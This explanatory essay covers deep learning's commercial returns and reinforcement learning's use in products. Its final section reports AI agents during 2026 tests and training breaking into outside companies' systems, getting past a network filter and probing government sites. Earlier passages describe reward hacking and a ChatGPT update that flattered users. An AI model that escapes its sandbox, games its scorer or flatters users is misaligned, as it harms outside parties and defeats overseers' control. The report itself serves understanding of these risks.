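Nvidia makes most of the GPUs used for deep learning. Its fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2016 covers most of 2015. The annual figures below come from its annual reports, and the last row comes from the results it published in November 2026.

| Fiscal period | Data-centre revenue | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $0.34 billion | +7% |
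| 2017 | $0.83 billion | +145% |
| 2018 | $1.93 billion | +133% |
| 2019 | $2.93 billion | +52% |
| 2020 | $2.98 billion | +2% |
| 2021 | $6.70 billion | +124% |
| 2022 | $10.6 billion | +58% |
| 2023 | $15.0 billion | +41% |
| 2024 | $47.5 billion | +217% |
| 2025 | $115.2 billion | +142% |
| 2026 | $193.7 billion | +68% |
| Third quarter of 2027 | $107.6 billion | +110% |

Annual revenue rose about 570-fold in ten years, but three years after AlexNet it was growing by only 7 per cent a year, and it was still around $2 billion when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. About 90 per cent of the eleven-year total came in the last three years, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. This boom supports the premise that deep learning is a general method, because language networks use the same kind of training. It provides little evidence about the commercial value of recognising photographs or playing Go.

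The series also reflects factors other than AI. In its early years it included chips for scientific supercomputers, and part of the rise in fiscal 2021 came from Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of network equipment. High prices also raise the figures. Nvidia's gross margin is 74.8 per cent, so customers pay about four times what its products cost to make.

Nvidia's data-centre sales in the latest quarter included $60.1 billion from the largest cloud companies and $47.5 billion from smaller cloud providers, industrial firms and other businesses, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. After first-quarter results, the Financial Times counted about $725 billion of capital spending planned for 2026 by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, up 77 per cent from $410 billion in 2025. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans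 further. These totals also include spending on assets such as warehouses, but data centres account for most of the growth.

Nvidia's sales are costs for its customers, who still have to earn that money back. Nvidia's own commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity grew from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters. If demand fell suddenly, it too would be left with large bills.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

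Technology start-ups like to publish an annualised revenue or "run rate", which is usually

run rate = revenue in the latest month × 12

A fast-growing company's annualized run rate is much higher than its revenue over the past year, and it assumes that the latest month is typical. In September 2026 several news outlets put OpenAI's run rate at $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, corrects this to $50 billion. The higher figure came from an attempt to apply Anthropic's accounting method to OpenAI. When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and the provider's share as a cost, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* gives a cruder explanation, that investors took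 an earlier figure of $40 billion and added the 70 per cent growth OpenAI had reported to them.

Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports that OpenAI's actual revenue in the third quarter was $10 billion, based on documents seen by the Wall Street Journal. Bloomberg reported the same figure from unnamed sources. Neither figure is audited. Annualized, that revenue would be $40 billion, well below the run rate for the end of September, because sales were still rising quickly.

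Anthropic's run rate was $47 billion in May, according to Fortune (2026), and $65 billion at the end of July. Better figures became available in October, when the company filed a prospectus for its initial public offering. US rules require the full-year accounts in a prospectus to be audited, but not the quarterly ones. The Anthropic figures in the next table come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash* and, for the third quarter, from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The last column is revenue divided by the sum of revenue and operating loss.

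| Company and period | Revenue | Operating loss | Share of costs covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | $0.04 billion | $0.55 billion | 7% |
| Anthropic, 2024 | $0.39 billion | $2.98 billion | 11% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | 36% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion | 96% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $0.57 billion | 97% |
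| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion | 48% |

OpenAI's loss is an "adjusted" figure, which usually leaves out the cost of paying staff in shares, so the two firms' percentages are only roughly comparable. Headlines about Anthropic often quoted a much larger loss, $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Most of this is an accounting charge that involved no cash payment. Investors had lent Anthropic money that they could exchange for shares, and as the shares rose in value, so did the debt recorded on Anthropic's books.

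Some of the revenue is less secure than its growth suggests. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers brought in about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in those nine months, and that many customers can leave at any time. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including other laboratories that trained their own models on answers from Anthropic's models.

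Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, so OpenAI's subscription revenue does not reflect any benefit they get from it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5 per cent of weekly users, which implies that more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week without paying.

### How many firms use AI

Most businesses had not adopted deep learning, even though products that used it had billions of users. In a Census Bureau survey covering 2017, fewer than 6 per cent of American firms used any of the listed AI technologies, which included machine learning, machine vision and speech recognition. Adopters employed about 18 per cent of workers, because large firms were much more likely to use these technologies. Kristina McElheran and colleagues report both figures in *AI Adoption in America* (2024).

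Since September 2023 the US Census Bureau has asked a large sample of firms every two weeks whether they use AI. At first it asked about use "in producing goods or services", and the share answering yes rose from 3.7 per cent to roughly 10 per cent in two years. In late 2025 it began to ask about use in any business function. A bakery that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements would probably have answered no to the old question but yes to the new one. The share rose to about 18 per cent, mainly because of the new wording, so joining the two series would overstate the growth in adoption.

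On the new question alone, the share rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). This growth is steady but much slower than that of AI companies' revenue. The two rates can differ because the survey counts a firm once, whether it spends $20 a month or $20 million. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that Anthropic had 11,900 business customers paying more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. Heavier spending by a small minority of firms can multiply revenue with little change in the Census figure.

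### Gains for the firms that use it

McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37 per cent. That figure would not show whether gains grew at firms that already benefited, because it includes effects of any size.

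Gains on individual tasks are better established. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed more than 5,000 customer-service workers as their company gradually gave them an AI assistant. Those with the assistant solved about 15 per cent more problems per hour, and the least experienced workers gained the most.

AI tools can speed up coding without a similar increase in the software people use. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. They found that AI tools increased coding activity by up to 180 per cent but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent, without a corresponding rise in downloads. A simple calculation makes the gap between coding and releases plausible. Suppose writing code takes 35 per cent of the work on a release and becomes 2.8 times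 as fast, while testing, reviewing and deciding what to build take as long as before. A release then needs 0.65 + 0.35/2.8 = 0.775 of the original time, so a team can produce 29 per cent more of them.

Anthropic's own figures need the same care. According to its prospectus, the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Revenue per employee rose less than fivefold in a year, from $1.4 million to $6.6 million, and much of that increase came from higher demand for its models.

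People also misjudge their own productivity. In an early 2025 experiment by the research organisation METR, sixteen experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. AI tools have improved greatly since, so the slowdown may well have disappeared. But the programmers' mistaken belief is still a reason to trust measured output more than surveys of managers.

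Some gains are real but did not come from deep learning. In 2014 eBay began translating listings automatically, and Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu estimate in *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (2019) that this raised exports on the site by 10.9 per cent. The system used statistical translation, which neural networks later replaced. The study shows that better translation can be worth money, so Google's later improvement probably brought a gain too, but the raters' scores don't show how large it was.

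### Does revenue pay for better AI?

The 2015 open letter describes a "virtuous cycle" in which useful products bring in money for research, which leads to better products. Between 2012 and 2017, Google funded its research mostly from search advertising, which was already very profitable before it used deep learning. AI may have made that business more profitable, but Google could fund research before its AI products had paid for themselves.

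Anthropic provides the best evidence for a cycle financed by AI products. From 2023 to 2025 its revenue covered about 30 per cent of its operating costs, and investors paid for the rest. In the first nine months of 2026 revenue covered about 96 per cent of those costs, including research and the training of new models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, so it has used only about $10 billion of outside money. Its income per dollar spent on computing rose from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

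Better products also appear to increase sales. The Wall Street Journal attributes Anthropic's lead over OpenAI partly to its coding tool, and Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* attributes OpenAI's recovery to new models and lower prices. Anthropic plans to use its models to speed up research on their successors. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, this is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company expects to lose to competitors if this effort fails.

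Anthropic's spending commitments, however, run well ahead of its revenue. It has committed to spend about $895 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the latest quarterly rate. Mint reports that about half of the total is due by the end of 2030, an average of over $100 billion a year. Tully examined seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70 per cent of them by value. Anthropic already needed extra capacity at short notice in the third quarter, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, says this caused its return to a loss.

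OpenAI is further from making a profit, since it spent more than two dollars for every dollar it earned in the third quarter. Together, the two companies had revenue of $27 billion in that quarter, an annual rate of $108 billion, compared with the $725 billion that four large technology companies planned to invest in 2026. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because data centres last for years and also serve other customers. But even very profitable companies now want outside money to fund this investment. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports that Meta was seeking to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, while investors worried about how much of the boom depended on debt.

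Some of the money also returns to the companies that invested it. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from the public in November 2026, the largest share offering on record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It sold another $26 billion of shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC, several of which sell it chips or computing. If Microsoft buys $1 billion of shares and Anthropic spends the money on Microsoft's data centres, Microsoft's sales rise by $1 billion although no outside customer has paid anything. Suppliers have good reasons to invest in a fast-growing buyer, but their sales to that buyer are then weaker evidence of demand.

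The 1980s show how such a cycle can stop. Expert systems were programs that applied rules engineers had written after interviewing specialists. The computer maker DEC used one called XCON to check that customers' orders included all the necessary parts. According to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, XCON was saving the company about $40 million a year by 1986, and the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Many firms then failed to deliver what they had promised. The market for the specialised computers that ran many expert systems had already collapsed in 1987, when cheaper ordinary machines could do the same work.

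The expert system XCON did save money, and the expert-systems industry had real sales, but the boom ended because more money did not make the programs much better. Specialists had to write and maintain every rule, the rules interfered with one another as their number grew, and the programs could not learn from experience. Deep learning networks, by contrast, improve with more data and computing, which money can buy. Sales are also far larger, with Anthropic earning more in one quarter of 2026 than the whole expert-systems industry did in a year.

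The comparison still helps in judging the finances, because a method can keep improving while its owners run out of money. Investors disagree widely about what the improvements will be worth. At its offering price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion including shares it has yet to issue, ten times the estimate of the research firm New Constructs. If revenue grows more slowly than the contracts require, laboratories will have to cut research even if their latest models are the best so far. Anthropic has some flexibility, because from 2027 it can end its lease of computing power from SpaceX with 90 days' notice, but its $110 billion agreement with Amazon runs until 2036.

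## Reinforcement learning in commercial products

By 2016, nearly all the neural networks in commercial products came from supervised training. AlphaGo had made reinforcement learning (RL) just as famous, but for several years few products relied on it, and its measured benefits were mostly small. This changed around 2022, when companies began using RL to train language models to follow instructions, and later to improve their mathematics and programming.

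### Google's data-centre cooling

Four months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Google had "finally revealed a commercial use for DeepMind", as the World Economic Forum's *Google harnesses the power of AI to cut energy use* (2016) put it. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, report that neural networks had reduced the energy a live data centre used for cooling by 40 per cent. The networks had learned from the records of thousands of sensors to predict the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE):

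PUE = energy used by the whole building / energy used by its computers

The software recommended the settings with the best predicted PUE. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so the software could rule out settings that would break the site's limits.

The 40 per cent saving applies only to cooling. Evans and Gao put the saving at 15 per cent of the site's overhead, which is all the energy not used by the computers. At a PUE of 1.12, roughly Google's average at the time, a building uses 12 units of energy on overhead for every 100 on computing. Cutting the overhead by 15 per cent saves 1.8 units out of 112, or 1.6 per cent of the electricity bill. That is still valuable given the size of Google's bills. The published evidence, however, is a graph of one typical day at one data centre.

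The 2016 system was probably not RL in the usual sense. Evans and Gao never use the term and describe supervised networks whose predictions guided the choice of settings. Later accounts credit RL more readily, and Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes it running across Google's global fleet from 2016. A later version, described in DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, was closer to RL and adjusted the cooling itself every five minutes at several sites. It saved about 30 per cent on average, though engineers had given up some possible savings by keeping it within narrower limits for safety.

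In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) say the algorithm in Google's data centres is similar to their own. Theirs is clearly RL, because every day it re-estimated the long-term effect of each action from all the data so far, including the results of its own decisions. It reduced energy use by about 9 per cent at a university and 13 per cent at a building with shops and flats. It alternated daily with the standard controller, so both faced similar weather, which makes the evidence for these smaller savings better than the evidence for the well-known 40 per cent saving at Google's data centres.

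### Recommendations, discounts and taxis

The simplest commercial form of RL is the bandit, named after slot machines. A bandit system picks one of several options, receives a reward immediately and updates its estimates. It works on the assumption that its choice does not affect later situations. The UCB rule that early Go programs used in their searches comes from bandit research. In 2010 Lihong Li and colleagues tested a bandit for choosing news stories on Yahoo's front page. Using records of 33 million page views, they estimated that a bandit that took the reader's characteristics into account would have brought 12.5 per cent more clicks than one that ignored them. Olivier Chapelle and Li ran similar tests on display advertising a year later, again with systems that did not need deep networks or planning.

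YouTube used a method closer to AlphaGo's. In 2019 Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google described a policy network that chose from millions of videos and learned by a policy gradient, the kind of update that had improved AlphaGo's policy network through self-play. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains the two corrections they needed. YouTube could not let an untrained network experiment on viewers, so it learned from records of what other recommenders had shown. Those records contain too many examples of videos that the other systems often showed. The training program therefore multiplied each example by

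(new network's probability of choosing the video) / (old system's probability of choosing it)

If the old system chose a video 20 per cent of the time and the new network would choose it 5 per cent of the time, the example gets a weight of one quarter.

The other correction was necessary because YouTube recommends several videos at once. If the system draws K videos and the network gives one of them a probability p, the update for that video is multiplied by K × (1 − p)^(K−1). When K is 16, this factor is 13.8 for a video with a probability of 1 per cent and 0.08 for one with a probability of 30 per cent. Training therefore makes promising but rarely chosen videos more likely to be recommended, instead of making a near-certain choice even more certain. In a live test, this correction increased the time people spent watching by 0.85 per cent.

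Facebook used a deep Q-network, the method used by the Atari agent, to decide whether to send a notification. The next table shows live results from Facebook and other companies. The results for DiDi, the hotels and Tmall come from the survey.

| Company | What RL decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Which videos to put on a shortlist | 0.85% more viewing time |
| DiDi, a Chinese taxi service | How much a driver's next position is worth | 1.3% more income for drivers |
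| China Lodging Group | The average discount on hotel rooms | 11.8% more revenue per available room |
| Two buildings in Luo's study | Cooling settings | 9% and 13% less energy |
| Alibaba's shopping site Tmall | How much stock to order | Stock held one to two days less |

In each case, RL made a narrow decision inside a larger system. At YouTube, another model arranged the final page, and at DiDi a conventional program still matched drivers to passengers. Where the older system was already good, the gain was around 1 per cent. The hotel result is much larger, but the trial covered only five hotels. Companies have more reason to publish successes than failures, so these figures probably overstate the method's benefits. Even so, the survey found that field applications outside games, robots and language models are rare, and few are well documented.

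### The dispute over chip layout

In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that RL could lay out computer chips. Their program placed a chip's large components on a grid one by one, then received a reward based on the estimated wire length and how crowded the layout was. They claimed that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those engineers made over months. Google used it for its TPU chips.

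Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and reported in 2023 that commercial software and simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, usually outperformed it. Google's team replied that Kahng's group had skipped training on earlier chips, a central part of the method, and had used much less computing. *Nature* investigated, let the paper stand, and published an addendum in 2024. By then, Google had used the program for three generations of TPUs.

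Google's use of the chip layouts is good evidence that they are acceptable. It does not show that they beat the best alternative, since Google's engineers could have adopted their colleagues' tool without fully comparing it with others. Settling the question would take a test on public chip designs, with both sides agreeing on the training and the computing budget.

### DeepMind's only customer

DeepMind, the company most closely associated with RL, lost £1.25 billion between 2017 and 2019, according to its filed accounts. Its 2018 report covers the first two years in the table, and the next report adds 2019. Its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2021) contains the first profit, and its report for 2024 contains the latest figures.

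| Year | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £54 million | −£302 million |
| 2018 | £103 million | −£470 million |
| 2019 | £266 million | −£477 million |
| 2020 | £826 million | +£44 million |
| 2023 | £1,527 million | +£113 million |
| 2024 | £1,325 million | +£174 million |

The revenue came from other companies in the Google group, which paid for research and technical services. The Next Web's *DeepMind's mounting losses show why it's hard to run an AI research* (2021) concluded that there was not yet a market for DeepMind's AI. Google waived repayment of a £1.1 billion loan, according to Bloomberg's *Google's DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020).

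DeepMind's later profits don't show that outside demand had appeared. Google's group decides what it pays its own subsidiary, and in 2024 DeepMind's revenue and expenses both fell by more than £200 million, which suggests payments roughly follow costs. The early losses are also weak evidence that RL had no value, because the money went to long-term research, including work on protein folding that did not use RL.

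### Why businesses were harder than games

A business has to define its own reward, and the obvious choice often fails. The researchers who set prices on Tmall could not reward revenue because it rose and fell with the number of visitors. They used revenue per visitor, but for everyday goods this was so erratic that training did not converge, so they rewarded changes in it instead. Luo and colleagues found it very hard to determine how large a penalty to give their program for exceeding a temperature limit.

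A badly chosen reward can also produce high scores and useless behaviour. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent circled in a lagoon, kept hitting the same three targets, and never finished the race. It still scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

Trials are slow and expensive outside games. Luo's program gathered about 10,000 training examples a month, while AlphaGo Zero's self-play generated that many positions in about four seconds. On Tmall, every bad price lost money, so the pricing program first learned from human specialists' past decisions.

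A good simulator would remove the need for live trials, but few businesses have one. Luo and colleagues write that a physics-based model of a building takes substantial effort to create. Small errors in a simulator can also grow with each step. An error that grows by 10 per cent a step is 117 times as large after 50 steps. Many companies therefore still train only on past records. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes one example, which extends YouTube's method.

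### Training language models on human preferences

Language models avoid two of these obstacles. A model can try out thousands of answers with some computing, and it doesn't need a simulated world to try them in. The remaining problem is the reward, since no formula can measure how clear an explanation is or how helpful a summary is. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind found a way to learn the reward from human judgments. People compared pairs of short video clips, a network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions became the reward. With about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

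OpenAI applied this approach to its language model GPT-3 in 2022 and called the result InstructGPT. Long Ouyang and colleagues describe the training, which had three stages. It began with supervised training on answers that about 40 contractors had written or chosen as examples. Contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request from best to worst, and a second network, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score r. For each pair of answers, the reward model's loss is

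loss = −log σ( r(better answer) − r(worse answer) ), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here σ(d) is the predicted probability that a person prefers the first answer. If the scores are 1.2 and 0.2, the prediction is 73 per cent and the loss is 0.31. If the two scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31. The formula has the same form as the Elo formula that chess federations use to rate players, and a lead of one point in r corresponds to 174 Elo points.

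In the last stage, the language model wrote answers, and a policy-gradient method raised the probability of those with a high value of

r(answer) − β × log( new model's probability of the answer / starting model's probability )

The second term is a penalty for drifting from the model that started this stage. Suppose β is 0.1 and an answer scores 2.0. If the new model is 20 times as likely as the starting model to write that answer, the penalty is 0.3 and the total is 1.7. If it is a million times as likely, the penalty is 1.4 and the total is 0.6.

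The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an approximation, and it is least reliable on answers that differ from the ones people have ranked. In 2022 experiments, Leo Gao and colleagues found that with enough optimisation the reward model's score kept rising while the quality it was supposed to measure fell. This is the same problem as the circling boat, and it has also affected a commercial product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to this behaviour.

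Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3 in about 85 per cent of comparisons between models of the same size. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. OpenAI used much the same method for ChatGPT later in 2022.

It is uncertain how much of this success is due to RL. The supervised first stage also improved the answers, and nearly all of the model's knowledge came from its earlier training on text. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on the ranked pairs without a reward model or trial and error. It did about as well as RL in their tests, and Meta used it for its Llama 3 models. The human comparisons may therefore have mattered more than the algorithm used to train on them.

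### Training on answers that a program can check

Rewards are more reliable in mathematics and programming, because software can compare a final answer with the known solution or run a program on test cases. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained by RL to reason at length before answering, but published few details. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method openly in January 2025.

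DeepSeek started from a model that had only learned to predict text. For each problem, the model wrote a group of answers. A right answer earned a reward, as did following the required format, and the training program compared each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes 16 answers, four of them right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes every step of a right answer more likely and every step of a wrong one less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the method needs problems that the model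 can already solve some but not all of the time.

DeepSeek tested its models on the 2024 AIME, a demanding contest for American school students.

| Model | Share of AIME problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before RL | 15.6% |
| R1-Zero, after RL alone | 71.0% |
| R1-Zero, most common of 64 answers | 86.7% |
| R1, with supervised examples and more RL | 79.8% |

R1-Zero learned from no worked solutions during this stage, so the rise from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent isolates the effect of RL unusually well. The rise could reflect new abilities or more reliable use of existing ones. Yang Yue and colleagues argued for the second explanation in 2025. In their tests, RL models solved more problems than the original models when each had one attempt per problem, but fewer when each had hundreds. Researchers at Nvidia countered that much longer RL training produced solutions the original model never found.

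The same year, Rulin Shao and colleagues used RL with random rewards to train one version of the Chinese model Qwen. Its score on a mathematics test rose by 21 points, compared with 29 when the rewards were correct. Other model families gained little or nothing from random rewards. RL apparently brought out behavior that Qwen had already learned, so a large gain on one model is poor evidence of what models learn from RL itself.

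### What these methods share with AlphaGo

| | AlphaGo Zero | InstructGPT | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | Model trained on text | Model trained on text |
| Source of the reward | Rules of Go | Predicted human preference | Known answers and format rules |
| Opponent | Itself | None | None |
| Tree search in training | 1,600 simulations per move | None | None |

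The training of these language models most closely resembles that of the original AlphaGo, whose policy network first learned to imitate people and then improved through a policy gradient with wins as the reward. InstructGPT also began with imitation and then used a policy gradient, but its reward came from a reward model instead of the result of a game. But policy gradients date from the early 1990s, and OpenAI researchers developed the version used for InstructGPT in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games.

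Most reinforcement learning for language models doesn't use tree search or self-play, which contributed most to the strength of AlphaGo's successors. DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search and reported that it did not scale well. A language model chooses among more than 100,000 word fragments at every step, while a Go player has at most 361 points to choose from. DeepSeek also found it hard to train a value network that could evaluate half-finished reasoning.

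### The family tree in DeepMind's anniversary accounts

In March 2026 Hassabis credited AlphaGo with leading to many later systems in science and mathematics. The case is strongest for AlphaProof, which he calls AlphaGo's most direct descendant. AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero's search and RL. It writes proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every step, so a completed proof serves the same role as a win in a game. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. Together with a geometry program, it earned 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours each.

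Google DeepMind's MuZero and AlphaDev also led to practical uses. MuZero learned how many bits to use for each frame of a video, which reduced the data needed for part of YouTube's traffic by about 4 per cent. AlphaDev used AlphaZero's method to find faster algorithms for sorting very short lists, and these algorithms later became part of a widely used programming library.

AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned mainly by supervised training on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had already determined. It used neither RL nor tree search. Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. At an event reported in The Korea Times' *DeepMind chief reunites with legendary Go player 10 years after historic match* (2026), Hassabis connected it with the creativity of AlphaGo's move 37. AlphaGo may have given DeepMind the money, staff and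 confidence to attempt the problem, but AlphaFold 2's success is evidence about supervised deep learning.

In AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. Like AlphaGo, it uses neural networks to guide a search with a clear measure of success, but it doesn't have to train those networks with RL. For the Gemini models, Hassabis claims only that the latest ones use "some of the techniques" from AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Google has not published enough about the models for outsiders to check how much of those systems' methods they use. ITPro's *'A definitive preview of the AI era'* repeats the claim but also describes AlphaGo as "a generation removed" from the boom in language models.

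### RL's growing share of training and the pauses of 2026

RL accounted for a small part of the compute used to train the first chatbots. OpenAI used 60 petaflop/s-days for the RL stage of its largest InstructGPT model, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. RL's share has since risen, although companies measure it in different ways.

| Model | What the figure covers | Compared with training the base model |
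|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Computing for RL | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Cost of RL and related steps | About 5% |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Computing for RL | About the same amount, according to xAI |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | Computing for all later training | Over 10% |

No comparable figures appear to be public for the leading models of 2026, but RL's importance to their developers became visible when safety incidents led them to stop some of their RL training.

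In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused for two weeks the RL training that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned RL run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic had found that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it announced that it had paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks.

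METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. That resembles the behaviour of the boat in CoastRunners, which also pursued points instead of what its designers wanted. But the break-in happened during a test, not during training, so it does not prove that RL caused the agents' behaviour.

The next incident did happen in training. On 20 September an agent got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and operation in which its most capable models could use tools. The Associated Press linked this wider pause to earlier cases in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

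These pauses would have made little commercial difference in 2016, because Google could have stopped training AlphaGo without delaying a product. They also reflect a change in what RL systems can do while they learn. AlphaGo could only place a stone, pass or resign, but a coding agent learns by running commands on real computers. A mistake in the barriers around it can affect people outside the company before anyone has scored its work.
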